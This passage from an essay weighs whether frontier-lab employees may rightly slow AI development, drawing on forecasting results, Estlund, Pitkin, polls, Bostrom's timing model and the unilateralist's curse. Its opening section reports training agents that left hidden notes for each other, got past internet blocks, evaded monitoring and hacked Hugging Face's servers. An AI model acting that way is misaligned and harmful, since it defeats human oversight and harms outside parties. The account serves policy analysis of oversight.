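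How much the argument justifies depends on what employees are supposed to know. Knowing what current systems do is different from predicting what future systems will do, and both differ from judging how much risk the benefits are worth. A researcher could be excellent at explaining why a model failed and no better than someone outside the field at judging how much danger the world should accept in exchange for a cancer drug.

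### What current systems do

The employees' claim is strongest here because they can see warning signs well before the public does, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store on 12 May. By 26 May they had used the same store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to block. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. The models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the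 warning signs.

Two employees emailed executives months before the breach to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to the New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

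But the staff sometimes misjudged what they saw. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using their message board to move around the network, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the leaders who handled a related outage did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Employees collectively knew a great deal, but no one person seems to have put it together. A right to halt the tests would have helped only if the people holding it had recognised the danger.

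Outsiders could also understand the systems once they had access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. Much of the employees' advantage therefore comes from their access. Companies could share that advantage by letting more people see the logs, without giving anyone new authority over the pace of development.

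### What future systems will do

Most arguments for slowing down concern systems that don't exist yet, so employees would need to be good at prediction as well as observation. The best available test of specialists against generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well at earlier forecasting. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, then debated within their own type, then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

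By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gave specialists a modest advantage on AI and no clear advantage overall:

| Measure | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to what happened on four AI questions | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Probability given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
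| Accuracy on all resolved questions, with specialists forecasting in their own fields | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The specialists were not necessarily lab employees, and four AI questions are very few, so the tournament is only limited, indirect evidence about the people who want to set the pace.

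Specialists have continued to underestimate AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters surveyed that April and May had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Employees who want a slowdown can fairly say that these errors all left the world with less time than experts expected. That is a reason to prepare early, but the errors are also a reason to doubt anyone, inside or outside a lab, who claims to know what the next model will do.

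Estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ widely. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% estimated by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Neither group moved far towards the other after long discussion.

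Insiders such as Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% or more, are much closer to the concerned group. But their views aren't representative of experts in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

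Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. So although superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, the results don't support giving less weight to their calm about catastrophe. Nobody yet has a record of forecasting extinction, and being right about mathematics benchmarks seems to be a poor substitute.

### How much risk the benefits are worth

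Suppose everyone accepts the researchers' forecast that a two-year slowdown would cut a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 6% to 5%. Maria is 30 and healthy, so she would benefit from the slowdown. Her father has a disease that will kill him within two years unless faster AI produces a treatment, which the researchers give a 4% chance. If each cares only about their own survival, Maria should want the slowdown and her father should oppose it. Nobody could work out whose interest should prevail by learning more about neural networks.

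Technical skill still has some bearing on the choice. Researchers can say whether a slowdown would improve safety, or whether a less drastic measure would do as well. In practice, facts and values are also hard to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the June evaluation continue, their training helped mainly with estimating the danger, but they were also deciding how much danger was acceptable.

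David Estlund, an American political philosopher, gives the best-known objection to inferring authority from knowledge. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines someone replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the better ones, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule.

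Estlund's reason is that authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, though he excludes some views, such as crazy or vicious ones. Nearly every reasonable person could accept that lab researchers know a lot about training models. But a nurse in Manila might reasonably doubt that they know how to weigh her patients' needs, and a farmer in Iowa might reasonably think that they care too little about jobs. On Estlund's view, such disagreement is enough to defeat a claim to authority based on the researchers' superior wisdom, and neither the nurse nor the farmer has to prove the researchers wrong.

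Estlund never fully settles who counts as qualified, and much depends on it. Under a strict enough standard, everyone who qualifies may defer to the researchers, but under a loose enough one, no system of government will pass, including democracy. Estlund thinks democracy can pass because it doesn't require anyone to accept that particular people are wiser than they are, and because it can still do better than choosing at random. He therefore leaves experts a large role as advisers to people who have authority for some other reason.

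Medicine works much like this. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Her obstetrician knew there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, but didn't mention it because she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and that a caesarean wasn't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told Montgomery about the risk and let her choose. The doctor knew far more about childbirth, but the choice would still have been Montgomery's even if the doctor had been right about caesareans.

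The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a patient decides about her own body, while the pace of AI development affects everybody. If everyone had to consent, any one person could block a new model or a pause. A closer comparison for a shared risk is an epidemiologist who thinks a city should close its schools. She may know more about the disease than anyone on the city council, but she can't order the closure unless the law gives her that power.

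Joseph Raz argued that people should obey a directive when it helps them act better on their own reasons. His followers would say that Estlund is too quick to separate knowledge from authority, because knowledge is often what gives a person authority. Passengers don't vote on whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and each does better to follow the engineer's instructions than to rely on her own inspection. Lab staff might have the same kind of authority over whether a sandbox will contain a model. Estlund could answer that the engineer also holds a licence under public rules. Raz's followers could reply that the licence is valuable only because engineers know more than passengers.

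Raz's reply doesn't apply to the overall pace of AI development, because Maria and her father have different reasons, and no single directive would help both of them act better on their own reasons.

### Bias from money, careers and selection

Employees who know a lot may also judge badly because of their own interests. Shares give them a reason to favour speed. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless Sam Altman returned, many expected to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal had put in doubt. Some employees have acted against this interest. Jacob Coxon left before his shares vested. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

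An employee's career can bias her judgment toward either speed or caution. An engineer who has spent ten years making models more capable will find it hard to believe that she should stop. A safety researcher may find it hard to believe that the danger is small, because her field attracts more money and attention when people are frightened.

Selection is harder to correct for. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to a frontier lab than people who think it is overhyped, so a lab's staff probably overestimates AI's importance compared with equally clever people elsewhere. Similarly, the 22-person study can't show whether its concerned specialists became worried because they learned more about AI or studied AI because they were already worried.

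Departures can push the other way. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. If worried staff leave, a vote among those who remain will show less concern, even if nobody has learned anything reassuring. A petition doesn't show what the whole workforce thinks either. In a post quoted by the AI blogger Zvi, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories of Pacing the Frontier made up 8–10% of frontier lab employees. The rest may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the petition.

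There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Estlund makes a related point about John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Even if education improves judgement, educated people might share some other trait that makes it worse, perhaps one nobody has identified. An outsider could reasonably say the same about AI researchers. She can still learn from them, but should give more weight to logs and test results that others can check than to a researcher's overall feeling about the future.

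### Mike Johnson and Ted Lieu

Politicians have used the expertise argument on behalf of the companies. On 13 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing the most advanced systems, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied in a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. He added that members didn't need computer science degrees to see that companies should be able to turn off AI agents that go rogue.

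Johnson is surely right that most members of Congress know less about AI than the people who build it. If he meant that Congress should therefore leave the decision to the industry, he committed the fallacy Estlund described. He also treated the people who know most as interchangeable with the corporations that employ them, although OpenAI's executives had overruled two employees who knew about the poor monitoring.

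Lieu's answer is strong because legislatures routinely rely on experts for knowledge they lack. Members of Congress can set the goal of safe flight and have an agency's engineers write the detailed standards. But Lieu chose an easy example, since almost nobody opposes an off switch. To set a pace, Congress would have to understand much more, including which training runs are dangerous and what a delay would achieve. A more modest version of Johnson's argument therefore still holds. Legislators will make bad rules if they don't know what is happening inside the labs, which is a good reason to get information to them.

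### The right to inform

Employees may find that the information isn't reaching people outside the company. Their position can be difficult, as it was for Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had argued inside the company against model designs that make a system's reasoning harder to read. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

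On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who had also helped METR analyse the logs. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information.

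The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak's was how he had communicated with METR, though he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni's was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she opened it by mistake, through access she had already asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before showing it to him.

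OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers over sensitive information, not safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published its evidence.

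Labs do have a good reason to keep some things secret. A leaked model design could help rivals catch up, which would speed up the race the three researchers wanted to slow. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', but told employees not to share model architectures with them. But architecture was exactly what worried the researchers at OpenAI.

A company can often disclose a danger without disclosing the system's design. For example, OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra acknowledged that people were substantially less able to monitor its reasoning. An employee who thinks the company is hiding such a fact should normally start with managers and the board, then go to an authorised evaluator or a public authority. Going to the press is easier to justify when the danger is serious and those routes have failed or would take too long. Even then, the employee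 should reveal no more than people need to understand the danger.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside their company. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who tell a nonprofit or a journalist. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help both sides. Employees would know when they were taking a risk, and the company would find it harder to invent a rule afterwards.

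None of this requires employees to have authority over the pace. Knowledge can justify a right to inform because the decision-makers lack that knowledge, and they remain free to reject the warning or ask someone else to check it. Montgomery's obstetrician likewise had a duty to tell her about the risk but no right to choose for her. Employees can abuse a right to inform by releasing only the most frightening logs, so they should also disclose evidence that weakens their case.

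On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals and the earlier warnings over monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they complained that OpenAI's reply to a previous letter, sent on 31 August, had omitted those warnings. The lawmakers cited the New York Times, whose sources were not authorised to speak publicly. If Congress was less qualified than the industry, as Johnson said, one reason was that OpenAI hadn't told Congress about its employees' warnings.

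## Is it elitist for so small a workforce to set the pace?

Even if employees told the public everything they know, they could still face an objection to who they are, which critics usually call elitism. This objection combines three complaints that are easier to judge separately. The first is that a few thousand people would decide for eight billion. The second is that these people are richer than nearly everyone else, live in a handful of cities and have unusual worries. The third is that they seem to think their own judgement should count for more than other people's.

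Calling a group small is a different complaint from calling it elitist. Hardly anyone calls a twelve-member jury elitist, because the court picks jurors at random from the public, while plenty of people call the House of Lords elitist even though it has hundreds of members.

### How many people work at the labs

In the post that Zvi quotes, Jasmine Wang counted 1,386 signatories of the July petition, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of frontier lab employees. That would put the total workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Wang called her figure a guesstimate, so it is worth checking against reported headcounts.

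Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. So together they had between 9,800 and 13,300 employees. Wang's range would leave about 600 to 7,500 people for Google DeepMind, Meta and everyone else. Since DeepMind employs 1,200 in London alone, the bottom of the range looks too low, but the top is plausible.

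These headcounts include salespeople and accountants. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, technical staff make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, which comes to about 3,000 people. If the other labs have a similar share, Wang's range implies 8,000 to 10,000 technical employees, or roughly one person in a million.

A group this small can easily share a mistake, but its size matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in under two years, and that growth didn't give its staff a better right to set the pace. If the labs hired another 100,000 people like the ones they have, critics would have much the same complaint.

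### How unlike everyone else they are

Lab employees are very well paid. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries alone averaged just under £791,000 (calculated by Dagens PS, *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*), which is nearly 20 times the British median for full-time work. Most of the rest was shares that staff can't yet sell on a stock exchange. Anthropic's personnel costs averaged $322,000 per employee in a single quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock (TechRadar, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*).

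Anthropic's stock market debut in late 2026 widened the gap. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 96% of the staff held equity worth more than $1 million and that about 600 people held more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Another firm, Sacra, counted only vested shares, assumed a lower valuation, and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million before tax. Both estimates come from models, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed individual holdings.

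Much of this wealth is in one city. The property company Redfin estimated that Anthropic's current and former employees could afford 9% of the homes in San Francisco, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The technical workforce is also becoming more senior, at least at Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%.

The staff's outlook is harder to describe, because the best evidence comes from people who chose to sign a petition. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks the labs are very close to AI that can beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. But few of the signatories left comments, and some, such as Dario Amodei, are executives.

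AI specialists in general are more optimistic about AI than Gao, and much more optimistic than the public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts it found through AI conference programmes. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

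These figures predate the events of 2026, but they suggest that an employee who wants a slowdown may be closer to the public than a typical expert is. But her reasons may differ from the public's. In the same survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Many lab employees worry most about recursive self-improvement. If they halted only that work, existing models would keep spreading through offices and call centres, and workers there who fear for their jobs would gain very little.

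### Acting for people without their authority

A group can be very unlike the public and still serve it well. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguishes acting in people's interest from having their authorisation. A neighbour who waters your plants while you are in hospital acts in your interest, but she can't sell your car, even for an excellent price, because you never authorised her to.

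People can also authorise a ruler who serves them badly. In Thomas Hobbes's theory, people who have authorised a ruler must treat his acts as their own, however badly he treats them. Pitkin thought this left out most of what people want from a representative. On her account, representing people means acting in their interest and responding to what they want. A representative may sometimes go against their wishes but then owes them a good explanation, and one who does so constantly isn't representing them at all. Pitkin also doubted that resemblance was enough, since a group could resemble the population perfectly and do nothing for it.

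Edmund Burke argued that people could have representatives they never chose. Birmingham had no member of Parliament in the eighteenth century, but on his theory of "virtual representation" it could rely on the members for Bristol, another trading city with similar interests. Burke accepted that this works only where the interests match. In 1792 he argued that Ireland's Catholics, who couldn't vote, could not rely on Protestants to represent them. Lab employees who slow AI down for everyone's sake are in a similar position to the members for Bristol, except that no one elected the employees. They would need some evidence that the public wants the same thing.

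### Five American polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. In these polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
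| Fox News, 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
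| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% | Counted with the party they lean towards |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

The wording clearly matters. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions within two weeks, and their totals differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to choose stopping or slowing down, while CBS's gave none. Fox asked about the use of AI, and a person could think that is moving too fast without having a view on research.

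Still, all five polls found a majority on the same side. Fox's poll found it in January, months before the public heard about the Hugging Face breach. Most Republicans agreed in three of the four polls with a party breakdown, though not in CBS's. No more than 8% of people in any poll wanted AI to move faster.

### Agreement is not a mandate

These results answer the complaint about rank fairly well, at least in the United States. Most Americans seem to agree with the employees who want a slower pace, so those employees are not putting their own judgement above the public's. It is harder for an executive to defend the current speed as what the public wants.

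But suppose 64% of the tenants in a block of flats tell a survey that the heating is too high. The boiler engineer needn't believe a landlord who says everyone is happy, but he still can't set the temperature himself, because nobody asked the tenants how cold they would accept, for how long, or whether they wanted him to choose. Similarly, none of the five poll questions mentioned employees, a length of delay or anything people would have to give up.

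Pitkin's requirement of responsiveness suggests also asking whether the employees would go back to work if next year's polls showed that most people wanted AI to speed up. If they would, they can fairly claim to be responding to the public. If not, they are relying on their own judgement, which the public happens to share for now. They might still be right to refuse, for instance because the danger is grave enough, but they shouldn't cite the polls as their authority.

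An American majority also leaves out the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 80% of Indonesians thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The evidence is weak, because Ipsos's online samples in China and Indonesia overrepresent educated city-dwellers and neither survey asked about the pace of development. But it doesn't support assuming that most people worldwide share the view of most Americans.

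### Who would pay for delay, and who for haste

People may disagree about the pace because they have different things to lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people alive now. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so the average person would live about another 1,400 years instead of 40. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

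Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model with a choice of date, the best number of years to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. A person's yearly death rate is m before the launch and n after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the person does best not to wait.

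Suppose p is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. By this formula, someone with 40 years left should want to wait about nine years. Maria, the healthy 30-year-old who wanted a slowdown, might have 50 years left and should want to wait about eleven, while her father, who has two years left, should want the launch today.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best launch date is even earlier. This gives the complaint about difference some force. Lab employees are among the most comfortable people alive, so when they choose to wait, they are choosing partly for people whom waiting would harm much more. A slowdown might cost the employees money too, but losing a few million dollars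 out of a hundred million is far less serious than losing the only treatment that would have come in time.

The model has serious limits. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, though extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He also sets aside most questions about who would get the benefits. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them still did not have them seven years later. If cures from superintelligence spread as slowly, poor people would have less reason to hurry than Bostrom's argument implies.

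In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. Employees could cite him to justify refusing to deploy an untested superintelligence, but mostly not to justify slowing all research today.

The harms of moving too fast fall on a different set of people. If an early launch went catastrophically wrong, everyone would suffer, and children would lose the most years. Smaller failures also hurt outsiders, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's models broke into its servers. People whose jobs AI can do would have less time to prepare, whether or not they ever used AI.

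Patients have fought experts over delay before. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They argued that dying people should be free to decide which risks to take, and within two years they had won places on committees that planned the government's AIDS trials. Employees planning a slowdown could learn from this by asking patients' groups how a delay would harm them and whether some medical work could continue. The comparison is limited, because an untested AIDS drug mainly risked the life of the person who took it, while faster AI development also risks the lives of people other than the patients who want it.

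### A small group that speeds AI up

People who want a slower pace can also make the charge of elitism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of "a shockingly elitist mindset" for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

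If rushing AI development requires that much consent, perhaps delaying it does too. A defender of delay could reply that it keeps the choice open, since people can build superintelligence later but can't reverse extinction. That is a good reply to Maria but a weaker one to her father, who will be dead by the time anyone reconsiders. However, he is asking everyone else to share a risk that only people in his position have reason to take.

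If a delay is short, most people lose little by it, and the case for requiring their consent is correspondingly weaker.

A small group is already speeding AI up. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide any ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the company's debut. Anthropic told investors that its own use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the same filing, the company acknowledged that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

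The complaint about size and difference applies to founders at least as strongly as to their staff, because founders are fewer and richer. The complaint about rank applies more strongly to anyone who speeds AI up against the wishes of most Americans than to anyone who slows it down in line with them. Founders may have another claim to decide the pace, such as ownership, but that would need a separate argument. The complaint also applies to employees who keep working, since a researcher is just as rich and unelected when she is making the next model more capable as when she is on strike.

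## Would a slowdown by employees be unilateral?

Employees who slow AI down might be making a mistake even if the public sympathises with them. Suppose a halt would do more harm than good. In any large group of honest, well-informed people, a few will probably misjudge this and favour the halt. If those few can impose it by themselves, the people who are most wrong decide for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. All of them want what is best for the world, yet the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest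 bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

The same thing happens in reverse when a project needs everyone's cooperation. Any one person can spoil it, so the most pessimistic person decides. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Employees who halt a project are spoilers in this sense.

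### Five people who can stop a project

Suppose a halt would be a mistake, and each of five engineers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So if any one of them can impose a halt, the chance of a mistaken halt is about 41%. If at least three must agree, the chance falls below 1%.

The vote helps this much only because the engineers make their mistakes separately. If their only source of error is a flawed paper they all rely on, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting will make no difference. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which a common source misleads all five 5% of the time and separate errors bring each engineer's total to 10%.

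| Who can impose the halt | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one engineer | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Requiring agreement also makes it harder to stop when stopping is right. Suppose a halt is needed and each of five engineers has an independent 60% chance of recognizing this. The chance of a halt is 99% if any one of them can impose it, 68% if three must agree, and 8% if all five must.

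### One engineer, one lab, several labs

A lone engineer can seldom stop a project openly, because a manager can usually give the work to someone else. If she is irreplaceable, her case falls in the first row of the table. She may still decline to do the work herself, since that requires only that refusing be permissible. But if she refuses in order to stop the project, she should ask why four colleagues who have seen the same logs are carrying on. They may know something she doesn't, or their shares in the company may be influencing them.

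How safe it is to let a large group within one lab decide depends on how many people a halt requires. Suppose each of 3,000 technical staff has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a halt. About 300 of them will then favour it. If any 250 can stop the lab's work, the mistaken halt will almost always have enough supporters, even though some 2,700 colleagues think it foolish. If at least half the staff had to agree, such a mistake would almost never happen. Organisers should therefore count the people who oppose a strike as well as those who will join it.

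Agreement among staff at several labs seems to protect even better against error, since staff at each company would have to make the same mistake. But these people often read the same essays and talk to each other, and some, like Jacob Coxon, have worked at more than one lab. The signatories of the July petition also all signed the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI helped to shape its wording. The petition's more than a thousand signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent assessments would be.

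The signatories' comments are more varied. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Their agreement is more persuasive than if both groups were repeating the same essay, because each could examine its own company's models, although the labs train their models in similar ways. But some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, so their shared fear doesn't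 show that they would all support a halt.

Staff could also share a mistake that favours speed. Everyone at a frontier lab chose to work there, and the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway could mislead a whole industry.

### Conformity and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues argue that when any one of several people could act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates. They call this the "principle of conformity" and describe three ways to follow it.

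Employees can pool their evidence and arguments. This is fairly easy within a lab but hard between labs, because so much is confidential. But discussion can spread one person's error to everyone, so employees should write down their own judgements before they talk, as participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament did.

Employees can also correct their own judgement. An engineer who could halt a project should ask what she would believe if everyone else in her position had considered a halt and rejected it. In one version of the paper's model, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the net benefit is above zero. If any one of four people can act, each should do so only if her estimate exceeds zero by about the typical error in such estimates.

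Or they can keep their opinions but let the group decide. The paper suggests following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or trying to predict how such a vote would go. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference the following February.

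These methods are awkward to apply at a lab. The institution to defer to is usually management, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to institutions can mean deferring to biased people. A staff vote would leave out people like Coxon, who have left, and people who never joined because they thought the work too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that a vote might have to include everyone the decision affects, but they don't settle who should take part.

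They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with his security clearance presumably opposed a leak, so the principle would apparently have told him to keep quiet. The authors concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, but say that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also accept that more conformity would make matters worse where other pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the concession about history in defence of acting alone.

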